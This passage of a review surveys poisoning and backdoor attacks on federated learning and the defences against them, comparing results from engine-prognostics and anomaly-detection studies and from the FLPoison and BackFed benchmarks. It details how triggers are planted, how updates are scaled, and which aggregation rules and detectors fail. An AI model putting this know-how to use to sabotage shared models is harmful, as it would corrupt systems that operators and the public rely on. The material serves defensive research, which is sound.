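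The accuracies are hard to explain as effects of poisoning. Each client had about 84,000 training samples, so flipping 1% changes about 840 labels, or 0.1% of all the training data. This could hardly reduce accuracy from 96.8% to 4.3%, especially when flipping three times as many labels did no harm. An accuracy of 4% on a two-class problem means that the model separates the classes well but swaps their labels, which suggests a software error. On UNSW, poisoning the features of a quarter of the client's data apparently raised accuracy from 80.3% to 90.2%. The learning rate was picked at random from a range spanning a factor of almost 100, so differences between runs may have little to do with the attack.

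A preprint by Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2024) describes the experiment with two clients instead of ten, but reports the same accuracy (0.0428) and ASR (0.9564) for label flipping at 1%. A new experiment in which the attacker had a tenth of the data instead of half would almost certainly have produced different figures. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence that feature poisoning is stealthier than label flipping.

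### A hidden failure warning in engine data

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on industrial sensors. It simulates four airlines, each with data from 50 engines, that jointly train a model to predict engine failures. The data come from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of engines that run until they fail. The model reads 17 sensors over 30 operating cycles, estimates how many cycles remain before failure, and warns if there are 30 or fewer. A rule sets the labels from each engine's recorded failure.

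The experiment compared an untargeted attack with a targeted one. In the untargeted attack, one airline multiplied its update by −10. The model's typical error rose from about 18 cycles to about 84 with every random seed, an increase that any test would reveal. In the targeted attack, an airline inserted an unusually low temperature at the end of 30% of its training samples and relabelled them as healthy. With plain averaging, the final model then missed 94.9% of imminent failures when the same low reading was present. Its performance on clean data did not change significantly.

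Finding no significant difference is weak evidence here, because Mitra and colleagues compared only five pairs of runs with a rank test. The smallest p-value this test can give for five pairs is 2/32, or 0.0625, so no difference could have reached the usual 5% level. They acknowledge that the test has little power. Still, the clean results stayed within the normal variation between seeds, so an airline monitoring them would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

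Krum, which adopts a single client's update, reduced the backdoor's success about tenfold. It was also the only rule tested that withstood two dishonest airlines out of four; the median and trimmed mean failed completely. Krum's theorem requires at least five clients even for one attacker, so it provides no guarantee here. Letting each airline keep its own final layer did not stop the backdoor, because the poison acts on the layers that the airlines share. Combining private final layers with Krum reduced the attack success rate to 2.8% and slightly lowered accuracy.

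This is dirty-label poisoning, because the attacker changes "failing" to "healthy". A clean-label version would put the low reading only on samples from healthy engines. A model trained on photographs tends not to learn a trigger from samples it can already classify without it. The same could happen here, but Mitra and colleagues did not test this.

The trigger also has to be plausible in a real engine. It lies 3.5 standard deviations below the average, and a value that low would occur about once in 4,300 readings if the temperatures were normally distributed. Mitra and colleagues say they have not validated it against real engine data. A sudden drop in one temperature while pressures and speeds stay the same may be physically impossible, and an airline could reject such readings before they reach the model. This check works even if another airline has poisoned the training, because an honest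 airline runs it when it uses the model.

### Missed anomalies without an attacker

Honest clients can cause a failure that looks much like a targeted attack. In the engine study, plain averaging of four honest airlines' models gave an error of 17.95 cycles, no better than the 17.92 they averaged by training alone. Training on their pooled data gave 13.77. *Fed-DTCN* (2026) reports a similar problem in network data, where a conventional federated detector did noticeably worse when clients had very different mixtures of classes. The paper's own detector, which gives each client a private part of the model, kept an F1 score near 96%.

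In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression classifier to detect anomalies in data from ordinary IoT systems and medical devices. It found 99.3% of the anomalies when trained on all the data in one place, but only 53.0% when trained by federated averaging across ten honest clients. The loss was concentrated in the two medical clients, where the federated model found 29.0% of the anomalies, compared with 91.7% in the other data.

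An operator could easily mistake this for sabotage, because the model classified 71% of medical anomalies as normal but worked well elsewhere and raised almost no false alarms. It still ranked anomalies above normal samples as well as before, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.995 for both models. The federated model's probabilities had shifted downwards, so most medical anomalies fell below the fixed alarm threshold of 0.5.

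Robalino-Díaz and colleagues then recalibrated the probabilities, which raised the share of medical anomalies found to 99.0%. However, 95% of the medical test samples were anomalies, so a model could score well by flagging nearly every sample. The following approximate counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Medical test samples | Centralised | Federated | Federated, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
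| Anomalies missed, of about 9,510 | 50 | 6,750 | 100 |
| Normal samples flagged, of about 490 | 430 | 0 | 380 |

Detection did collapse, but the initial 99% is less impressive than it looks because the centralised model also flagged almost nine in ten normal medical samples. Recalibration largely restored that behaviour. The input features also seem to include the proportion of anomalous events in each sample, which would come close to revealing the correct label.

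The cause isn't entirely clear either. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues blame the extreme mixture of classes at the medical clients, but clients with 95% anomalies should, if anything, push a model towards raising more alarms. Their tables also list inconsistent client sizes, with 113 samples in total for the first client in one table and 3,049 in that client's test set alone in another.

Two signs distinguish this failure from a backdoor. First, it affects ordinary samples, so a labelled test set with separate scores for medical data reveals it, whereas a backdoor appears only when the trigger is present. Second, it varies widely between rounds. The model found every medical anomaly in round 4, 90% in round 16, 0.3% in round 19 and 29% in round 20. All ten clients took part in every round, so the server's choice of clients did not cause these swings.

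Neither sign rules out label flipping, because it also affects ordinary samples and its effects can vary from round to round. If a dishonest hospital relabelled its anomalies as normal, the operator might see much the same pattern. To test whether uneven data alone could cause the failure, the operator can repeat the training with data known to be honest, divided among clients in the same uneven way. If the failure returns, the uneven division could explain it without an attacker, though an attacker could still be making it worse.

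## Benchmarks that test defences against both kinds of attack

Most of the experiments so far tested a few attacks against a few defences, and they differed in the share of dishonest clients and the timing of the attack. Two benchmarks run many attacks and defences under common conditions. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents FLPoison, which covers untargeted and targeted attacks. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on backdoors.

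Both benchmarks include detectors as well as robust aggregation. A detector identifies suspected attackers and drops their updates. *PoCQ* (2026) points out that Krum, the trimmed mean and the median don't do this. They limit the influence of unusual updates within a round, but keep no record of clients' behaviour and never exclude a client.

### What a server can examine

The simplest checks measure an update's length, its distance from other updates and the angle between them. In an invented example, each honest update has two perpendicular parts of length 1, one shared by all clients and one that reflects the client's own data. A client with poisoned data adds a third part, perpendicular to both, which has length 0.3 and carries a backdoor. The table compares four updates with one from another honest client.

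| Update | Length | Distance from an honest update | Cosine with an honest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Honest, but with its sign reversed | 1.41 | 2.45 | −0.50 |
| With backdoor, boosted tenfold | 14.46 | 13.82 | 0.49 |
| With backdoor, not boosted | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.49 |

A defence can detect the boosted update with a limit on length and the reversed update by its angle. The unboosted backdoor update is only 2% longer than an honest one, which is less than the usual difference between honest clients' updates. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues similarly note that robust aggregation usually catches large outliers but may miss subtle changes.

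A clean-label client trains normally on real images with plausible labels, so its update should look like the last row. The extra part may be even smaller, because the model still learns mostly about dogs from an altered picture of a dog.

Other defences look for groups of similar updates. FoolsGold assumes that an attacker's clients share a goal, so their updates resemble each other more than those of honest clients with non-IID data do. It adds up each client's updates over the rounds, compares the totals by cosine similarity on the most important output-layer parameters, and reduces the weight of clients that are too alike. This method is suited to defending against an attacker who poses as many clients. It cannot work against an attacker with only one client, and it may also reduce the weight of honest clients whose data are similar.

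DeepSight estimates what kind of data each client trained on. It measures how much each client's update changes the parameters for each output class, compares the models' predictions on random inputs, and compares the changes in the output layer's biases. It flags clients whose updates are concentrated on a few classes, then clusters all the clients and rejects clusters with many flagged members.

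Wrong labels help DeepSight because they unbalance the classes in the client's training data. In both benchmarks, the attacker usually poisons 20 images in every batch of 64. If the client's data were evenly spread over ten classes, relabelling those 20 images would raise the target class's share of the batch from 10% to about 38% ($(20 + 4.4)/64$). A clean-label attack would leave the share at 10%.

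FLAME clusters the updates by angle, discards those outside the main cluster, clips the rest to the median length and adds noise. The clustering is meant to remove clearly deviant updates, and the clipping and noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. A clean-label update would probably fall in the main cluster, so only the clipping and noise could stop it.

Tests on held-out data reveal most untargeted attacks and the loss of a whole class, but not a clean-label attack on one photograph.

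The remaining approach is to look for the backdoor itself. In FLIP, clients try to reconstruct possible triggers and train the model to ignore them. In BackdoorIndicator, the server trains the shared model on a harmless task of its own, using images unlike the training data, and checks how well the models that clients return perform that task. The server doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or target class. These methods could in principle find a clean-label backdoor, which also has a trigger, but not an attack meant to cause an error on a single unaltered image, which has none.

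### FLPoison's two averages

Zhang and colleagues tested all 2,040 combinations of 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two training procedures, and IID or non-IID data. Depending on the procedure, clients took one training step or made several passes over their data in each round. Every client took part in every round.

Eight of the attacks alter updates to lower overall accuracy. They include random noise, reversed updates, the small-shift attack by Baruch and colleagues, and the optimised attack by Fang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues call the other seven data poisoning, but five also manipulate the training or the update. All seven are targeted, so the benchmark is a cleaner comparison of untargeted and targeted attacks than of model and data poisoning.

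The table shows averages over the attacks, training procedures and data splits. Numbers in brackets show each defence's rank among those with a result. DnC, a defence from *Manipulating the Byzantine*, finds the direction in which updates vary most and drops the updates farthest along it.

| Defence | MNIST, untargeted: accuracy | MNIST, targeted: accuracy | MNIST, targeted: ASR | CIFAR-10, untargeted: accuracy | CIFAR-10, targeted: accuracy | CIFAR-10, targeted: ASR |
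|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 89.6% | 76.7% | 57.2% | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% (1) | 94.2% | 18.8% (1) | 72.0% (1) | 71.3% | 46.3% (8) |
| DnC | 83.3% (2) | 86.9% | 53.2% (11) | 69.8% (2) | 69.5% | 17.6% (4) |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% (3) | 91.5% | 75.6% (15) | 65.4% (7) | 70.8% | 54.5% (10) |
| FLAME | 76.6% (4) | 95.3% | 22.2% (2) | 67.4% (4) | 67.8% | 17.9% (5) |
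| Median | 72.5% (7) | 90.1% | 42.4% (9) | 68.8% (3) | 73.7% | 54.5% (10) |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% (15) | 92.7% | 32.5% (5) | 64.6% (8) | 68.0% | 8.6% (1) |

Under plain averaging on MNIST, accuracy was 62.4% after untargeted attacks, which any test would reveal. After targeted attacks it was 89.6%, but the model misclassified more than three quarters of the inputs the attacker had chosen.

Norm clipping is the clearest case of a defence that helps against only one kind of attack. It raised accuracy under untargeted attacks on MNIST by more than 15 points but lowered the average ASR by only about one point. Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging against untargeted attacks on MNIST but had the lowest ASR of any defence on CIFAR-10, probably because it discards the updates it doesn't select. Plain averaging includes a small part of every poisoned update in each round, and these can build up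 into a backdoor.

FLTrust ranked first on both measures on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 its ASR was 46.3%, eighth of the 15 defences with a result. Its direction check works very well against reversed updates but only reduces the influence of a backdoor client whose data are mostly clean, as in Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch experiment. On MNIST, DnC ranked second against untargeted attacks but eleventh against targeted ones. It ranked fourth against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10.

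These rankings depend on the dataset, so the benchmark doesn't identify a single best defence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that FLTrust and DnC are best against model poisoning and FLAME against data poisoning. FLAME was in the top five on all four ranked measures.

### What the averages hide

Unlike the targeted averages, the untargeted ones seem to include each defence's attack-free run as a ninth case alongside the eight attacks. For MNIST with IID data and one training step per round, the accuracies listed by defence average 77.9%, while those listed by attack average 75.5% and reach 77.9% only if the attack-free figure is added. If plain averaging scored about 97% without an attack, its mean accuracy under the eight attacks was about 58%, not 62.4%.

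The share of dishonest clients probably also differed between the datasets. It appears to have been 24 of 50 on MNIST and 4 of 20 on CIFAR-10. Krum's theorem requires more than $2f+2$ clients, where $f$ is the number of dishonest ones. With $f=24$ that means at least 51, so the MNIST runs were one client short. Bulyan would need at least 99. The poor results of Krum and Bulyan on MNIST therefore show how they perform outside their guarantees and don't contradict them.

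The same difference may explain why the small-shift attack was weaker on CIFAR-10. Averaged over defences, the attack reduced accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST, but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. It sets the size of its shift from the number of dishonest clients, and with these settings the shift would be about 1.4 standard deviations on MNIST but only 0.16 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the weaker result to the small shift, though they describe it as a failure to adapt to the dataset.

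Averaging results over IID and non-IID data hides how badly some defences fail on non-IID data. On MNIST with one step per round, FLAME's accuracy under untargeted attacks was 94.4% on IID data and 55.0% on non-IID data. DnC's fell from 95.1% to 66.1%, and FLTrust's only from 95.4% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when data are non-IID.

An average over attacks also gives each one equal weight, although a real attacker would choose the one that works. FLTrust's ASR of 18.8% on MNIST could mean that every attack succeeds on about a fifth of its inputs, or that one attack almost always succeeds and the other six rarely do, since one complete success in seven contributes 14 percentage points. An operator would need to make very different decisions in these two cases. The average also depends largely on which attacks are included. Across all defences on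 CIFAR-10, the average ASR ranged from 5.1% for one attack to 74.2% for a simple pixel-pattern backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues combine accuracy and ASR into a single robustness score:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + 1 - \text{ASR}$$

A defence that loses no accuracy can score at most 2, and only FLAME and Multi-Krum reached about 1.75. Useless models can score too high. A digit classifier that gave the same answer for almost every image, but never the attacker's, would have about 10% accuracy and an ASR of zero, so it would score 1.1. Norm clipping on MNIST scores only about 1.2, despite an accuracy of 91.5%.

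In a further test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of dishonest clients from 10% to 48%. Accuracy fell by 15 to 35 points under the untargeted attacks. It hardly changed under the targeted attacks, but their attack success rate (ASR) rose by roughly 4 to 37 points. An operator who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss both a backdoor and a large increase in the number of clients planting it.

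### BackFed's attack and recovery windows

Dao and colleagues used a weaker and more realistic attacker, who controls 10% of clients. The server picks clients at random and has no clean data. After the model has converged, malicious clients attack whenever the server picks them during the next 300 rounds. Training then continues for another 300 rounds without an attack to see how long the backdoor lasts.

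In the CIFAR-10 runs, the server picks ten of 100 clients per round. On average one of the ten is malicious, so about a third of rounds have no malicious client. The table shows results for a fixed pixel pattern. "Final ASR" is the average over the last 30 attack rounds, and "survival" is the number of later rounds in which the ASR stayed above 50%. The last column shows results when malicious clients attack in a single round and scale up their updates.

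| Aggregation | Final ASR, repeated attack | Highest ASR | Rounds survived | ASR, one scaled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 | 0.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 | 0.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 | 75.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 99.6% | 30 | 100.0% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 | 0.0% |

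Norm clipping and the trimmed mean stopped the scaled attack completely but did little against the patient one. Krum stopped the patient attack but did little against the scaled one. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum failed because the scaled updates, though far from the honest ones, were close to each other. On FEMNIST, however, Krum stopped the scaled attack too, with an attack success rate of 0.6%.

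The last defence, robust learning rate, compares the signs of the clients' changes to each parameter and reverses the change when too few clients agree. The ASR was low at the end of training but had reached 100% at some point before that, which might be enough for an attacker who needs the backdoor only once. The defence also reduced accuracy so much that the low final ASR means little. When Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch without any attack, accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging, 73.3% with norm clipping, 70.8% with the trimmed mean, 68.2% with Krum, 54.1% with the median, 27.9% with robust learning rate and 10.2% with FoolsGold.

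With plain averaging, the backdoor survived for 263 rounds, much longer than the effects of label flipping in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment, probably because no images from honest clients contradicted the pattern. A higher server learning rate plants the backdoor faster but also lets later updates from honest clients erase it faster. Dao and colleagues suggest a rate of 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise.

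The A3FL and IBA attacks optimise the trigger instead of using a fixed pattern. IBA's final attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100% under plain averaging and every aggregation rule in the table except robust learning rate, where it was 60.8%. Dao and colleagues say no robust aggregation rule reliably stops such attacks. However, the optimised triggers already worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any client had poisoned the model. Much of their success therefore comes from adversarial patterns rather than poisoning.

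Distributed backdoors, in which each malicious client plants part of the trigger, did worse than a fixed pattern of the same size (37.8% against 58.2% on CIFAR-10, and 0.2% against 65.2% on FEMNIST). The original experiment assumed that all the attacker's clients take part in the same rounds, which rarely happens when clients are selected at random.

### Detectors that do worse than chance

Dao and colleagues also tested six detectors. Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious updates that are flagged. These are the CIFAR-10 results for the fixed pattern, in rounds with at least one malicious client.

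| Detector | Precision | Recall | Final ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 84.2% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% |
| RFLBAT | 26.3% | 36.2% | 39.0% |
| Multi-Krum as a detector | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 51.9% |

A round with at least one malicious client has about 1.5 of them on average, so a detector that flagged clients at random would have a precision of about 15%. FLAME and DeepSight had lower precision than this because they flagged honest clients at a higher rate than malicious ones, which would increase the attacker's share of the remaining updates. This may be why the ASR was higher with FLAME than with plain averaging. Honest non-IID clients can look more like outliers because they differ from one another, while the malicious clients all learn the same pattern.

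Multi-Krum's good result depends on information that a real server wouldn't have. Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious clients in each round, and it flagged exactly that many, so its precision and recall are equal. IBA still had an ASR of 100% when Multi-Krum caught 81.8% of the malicious updates.

FLAME fails here but was one of the best defences against targeted attacks in FLPoison, which tested it under quite different conditions. In FLPoison every client reports in every round, so FLAME has 20 or 50 updates to cluster, and the same attackers are always among them. In BackFed it has ten updates, often with at most one malicious, and the attack starts only after the model has converged. DeepSight's results are inconsistent even within BackFed, so a detector's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. On FEMNIST, with 30 clients per round, DeepSight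 caught 93.7% of the updates carrying the fixed pattern, with a precision of 58.1%.

### Errors in published attacks

Some published attacks may also look stronger than they are. Dao and colleagues read the code that researchers had released and found several errors:

- Most attacks added the trigger after the software had normalised the image. A real attacker has to add it to the original picture.
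- A3FL let altered inputs range from −2 to 2, although Dao and colleagues say the correct range was 0 to 1.
- 3DFed, an attack built to get past several defences, miscalculated distances in its version of DeepSight, which made DeepSight much worse at detecting it.
- Neurotoxin, an attack meant to produce lasting backdoors, used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it.

Whether the range of values in the A3FL case was an error depends on the kind of normalisation, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation can legitimately give values from about −2 to 2. But the attack became much weaker after Dao and colleagues corrected the code, so the range clearly affected the result.

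The abstract of a later version of *BackFed* adds that most backdoor attacks need excessive training time and computation. A server could hinder them by setting a deadline for updates, but this would be less useful against clean-label data that an attacker prepared in advance, because the client trains on that data in the normal way.

These corrections don't apply to every attack, and Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their own code may contain errors. But the corrections mean that a defence evaluated only with its rivals' published code could have been tested against an attack that is impossible in practice, or compared with a faulty copy of an older defence.

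### No clean-label attacks

Neither benchmark appears to include a clean-label attack. FLPoison's seven targeted attacks are label flipping and six attacks that give altered or rare inputs the attacker's label. In BackFed, Dao and colleagues describe data poisoning in general as adding a trigger to samples and changing their labels to the target class. They also note that BackFed has no sensor or medical data. FLPoison has only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

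Recent papers on new defences often leave out clean-label attacks. *FLAegis* (2025) and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) both use label flipping as their data-poisoning test and take their other attacks from model poisoning. *FLAegis* says dirty-label attacks are especially relevant because they require control of only the labels, not the training, but clean-label attacks don't require control of the training either. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* assigns the flipped labels at random, so its label-flipping test doesn't cover targeted attacks.

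Sagduyu and colleagues' attack on vehicle messages leaves the labels unchanged, but their defence examines samples on the client's device rather than updates at the server.

Such tests can therefore support a claim that a defence "stops poisoning" only for wrong labels and manipulated updates. The attacks these tests leave out could be harder or easier to stop. A clean-label update has no surplus of one class for DeepSight to find, and it may be closer to honest updates in length and angle. But its influence on the target is indirect, so even modest clipping or a few honest clients might cancel it. A defender cannot tell from the results for label flipping which effect is larger.

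Adding clean-label attacks would not be difficult in principle. A benchmark could run gradient matching and a label-consistent trigger alongside their dirty-label counterparts, with the same clients and the same number of poisoned images.

### Honest clients that look malicious

Every detector that looks for unusual updates risks excluding honest clients with unusual data. *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains that when each client has only some of the classes, honest updates form several groups that point in different directions. Krum may then switch between groups from round to round, or select a malicious update that lies between them. The median and trimmed mean can miss a change that is small in every parameter but large overall.

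Dao and colleagues measured false alarms in rounds without any malicious clients. FLAME flagged 39.3% of the honest updates, DeepSight 25.6%, RFLBAT 7.7% and FLDetector 5%. BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.1%, so its recall of almost 100% against some attacks doesn't show that it can distinguish malicious updates from honest ones. Multi-Krum flagged none, but only because its expected number of attackers had been set to zero.

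With ten clients per round, FLAME would discard about four honest updates each time. Its accuracy was still 72.6%, about two points below plain averaging. Overall accuracy may understate the harm, because the discarded updates are likely to come from clients with rare classes.

In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha and Cordeiro (2026) try to reduce both the number of false alarms and the harm each one does. Their detector focuses on the most important layers and checks suspected clients again, which can clear honest ones. If a client is still flagged as malicious, its update is replaced with a scaled-down copy of one from a similar trusted client. On non-IID data, they report false-positive rates below 10%, compared with 31–32% for the nearest comparably effective method, and an ASR below 2.1% for every dataset and attack they tested.

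A 10% false-positive rate is still high when attackers are rare. Suppose a detector catches every malicious client and flags 10% of honest ones. About half of the flagged clients are honest if 10% of all clients are malicious, and about 91% are honest if 1% are malicious. The substitute update keeps the average from changing too abruptly, but it cannot replace what the model would have learned from data that only the excluded client had.

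*GShield* learns what normal updates look like by clustering updates by angle and fitting a Gaussian distribution to the honest ones. It doesn't assume a particular distribution of client data. But a better model of honest angles won't reveal a clean-label update whose angle is similar to an honest update's.

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) also reports that defences based on the updates misclassify honest clients. It uses remote attestation instead, in which secure hardware proves to the server which program a device has run, so the server does not have to judge clients by how unusual their updates are. Attesting only the training program would stop boosted or reversed updates, but it would not detect photographs that an outsider had altered, because the program would still run correctly on them.

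### Clean data at the server

FLTrust did well in FLPoison partly because its server had data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Dao and colleagues left it out of their tests, arguing that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy guarantee of federated learning. However, Nguyen and colleagues note in their review of data in federated learning that on MNIST ordinary aggregation is very vulnerable to backdoors unless the defence has a clean validation set.

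The objection does not always hold, because an operator can buy or photograph a few hundred street scenes without taking anything from the clients. The objection is more convincing for private messages, medical records or a home's network traffic, where a small public sample may not resemble the clients' data. A server sample with no intrusions would also give FLTrust a poor reference for clients whose traffic includes them.

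GShield and FedSurrogate compare clients with each other instead of relying on clean data held by the server, so they need enough honest clients. BackdoorIndicator needs only images unlike the training data, which are easy to collect, but in BackFed it raised too many false alarms to be usable. Clean data would not be enough to stop a clean-label attack that targets one photograph, unless the server happened to have that photograph.

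### Updates hidden by secure aggregation

Comparing clients requires someone to see their individual updates, and secure aggregation prevents this. In a simple version, pairs of clients agree on random numbers that cancel in the total. If one client's value is 5 and another's is 3, they might agree on a random number $r$ and send $5 + r$ and $3 - r$. The server can compute the sum, 8, but cannot recover either value.

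Secure aggregation protects clients from a server that tries to reconstruct their data by showing it only the sum of their updates, although *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) shows that the sum can still leak information about the data. It also prevents the server from using Krum, the median, FLTrust, FoolsGold, DeepSight and FLAME in their usual forms. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that researchers usually design robust aggregation without considering privacy and assume access to raw or lightly processed updates. FLPoison and BackFed give the server that access, so their results don't apply directly to a system with secure aggregation.

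*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two ways around the problem. PEAR computes similarities between encrypted updates and uses those similarities as weights. FedGT uses group testing, which examines clients in groups instead of individually. For example, a server could arrange 16 clients in a four-by-four grid and receive the eight row and column sums instead of 16 updates. If one row and one column look bad, the server suspects the client where they cross. Smaller groups reveal more about each client, but larger ones dilute the attacker's effect.

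*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) examines only the combined model. Selected clients test it on their own data and report their losses. If the losses look too high, the server lowers the reputation of the clients that trained in the previous round. It chooses clients with high reputations for the next round. The clients' updates stay hidden, and the server needs no test data.

This should work best against untargeted attacks, because they raise the loss for almost every client, though a dishonest client could still report a false loss. A backdoor or a clean-label attack on one image would barely change honest clients' losses, so the clients responsible could keep their good reputations.

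## Evidence from production-scale simulations, device testbeds and the field

In the benchmarks, the attacker controls between a tenth and almost half of the clients. A researcher can easily arrange that in a simulation with 50 clients, but a phone keyboard may learn from hundreds of millions of devices. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2022), Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most poisoning research assumes far too many dishonest clients, and that untargeted attacks do little harm when the number is realistic.

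### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of federation. In a cross-device system, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and the server picks a small fraction each round. In a cross-silo system, the clients are 2 to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all take part in every round.

"Back to the Drawing Board" estimates that an attacker on a cross-device system could poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients and take over the training software of at most 0.01%. Earlier work on untargeted attacks typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were compromised. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to compromise 250 million phones to reach a quarter of its clients, and 100,000 to reach 0.01%.

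The argument for such low limits is mostly about cost. An attacker who buys phones pays about $25 each, or $2.5 million for 100,000, then has to break their security, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach more than 10% of clients, but could probably also control the server, which would make defences there useless.

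These limits are expert judgements from surveys and a Google workshop, not measurements, and two of the four researchers worked at Google. They assume the provider can keep out fake clients. A clean-label attacker may not need to break into any phones. If many people saved an altered picture from the internet, it could enter the training data of far more clients than the attacker could afford to buy.

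### Untargeted attacks at realistic levels

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated cross-device systems with 1,000 to 34,000 clients. The table shows the accuracies they reported for plain averaging. "Purchase" is a dataset of shopping records.

| Dataset | Clients | Picked per round | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Poisoned updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
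| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's introduction gives the FEMNIST figures above, but its results section puts the loss at about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 points for poisoned updates.

With norm clipping, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, no attack at these levels reduced accuracy by more than one point. The loss usually stayed below one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending poisoned updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm clipping and did not fall with the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that simple defences that need little computation are enough to protect production systems against untargeted poisoning.

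They also call plain averaging highly robust, but this claim is much weaker. Their attacker multiplies its update by an enormous number, and they acknowledge that the model stops learning as soon as the server picks one such client. On FEMNIST, 0.01% of clients is about three. The server would pick one of them roughly every 200 rounds, so the chance that it picks at least one during the 500 rounds of training is about 90%. The reported accuracy is the best from any round, so in most runs it was probably measured before the attack destroyed the model. An operator who kept old versions could recover that earlier model, but could not safely continue training without clipping.

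The CIFAR-10 row is also odd because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, a share that no fixed group of attackers could produce.

The study doesn't test targeted attacks, but Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, yet fails as an untargeted attack even without a defence. They leave clean-label attacks on cross-silo systems to future work and call them "not relevant" to cross-device ones, because nobody inspects the data on a phone. That is reasonable if the phone's owner is the attacker, but an outsider's altered photographs would still have to get past the owner.

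### Backdoors with few attackers

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested targeted attacks on a digit recogniser trained on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model read 7s written by certain people as 1s, and boosted its updates to replace the shared model. Unlike in earlier experiments, honest clients could have correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s.

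The attack worked much better when 3.3% of clients were malicious, an average of one attacker per round, than when 0.33% were. It became less successful as that share fell below 1%. It also became less successful as the attacker targeted more people's handwriting, because the model had to learn more exceptions and honest clients had more examples that contradicted them.

Norm clipping also worked. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, even though the attacker knew the limit and trained to stay within it. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little random noise to the model weakened the attack further.

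The best-known reply is a paper by Wang and colleagues subtitled "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning". Their edge-case attack targets inputs that hardly any honest client has, which removes the correction by honest clients that Sun and colleagues had built into their test. The two results are compatible because a few attackers may struggle to change how a model reads common 7s, but they have less training by honest clients to overcome on a rare kind of input.

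In the 2025 benchmark by Dao and colleagues, clipping likewise stopped a single boosted attack on CIFAR-10, but not a prolonged attack by 10% of clients. That share is a hundred times the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning. A comparable test of clean-label attacks at 0.1% or below still seems to be missing.

Results from centralised training suggest that such a test is worth running. If 0.1% of clients have an average amount of data and poison all of it, 0.1% of the training data is poisoned. Gradient matching succeeded about 80% of the time on ImageNet with 0.05% of the images altered, and the *Checkerboard* backdoor used 0.04% of CIFAR-10, so by those standards an attacker with 0.1% of clients would have enough poisoned data. Averaging could still cancel its effect. Untargeted attacks fail at the same level, but they have to overcome honest training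 on every kind of input, so their failure doesn't show that targeted poisoning would fail too.

### How much one client weighs

The effect of a few dishonest clients depends on how often the server picks them and how much weight it gives them. The next table compares two federations in which all clients have equal amounts of data. The first has the same numbers as Yang and colleagues' clean-label experiment.

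| | One attacker among 10 clients, 5 picked per round | 1,000 attackers among 1,000,000 clients, 1,000 picked per round |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular attacker takes part | 50% | 0.1% |
| Chance that at least one attacker takes part | 50% | 63% |
| Weight of one attacker that takes part | 20% | 0.1% |
| Attackers' average weight in rounds with at least one | 20% | 0.16% |
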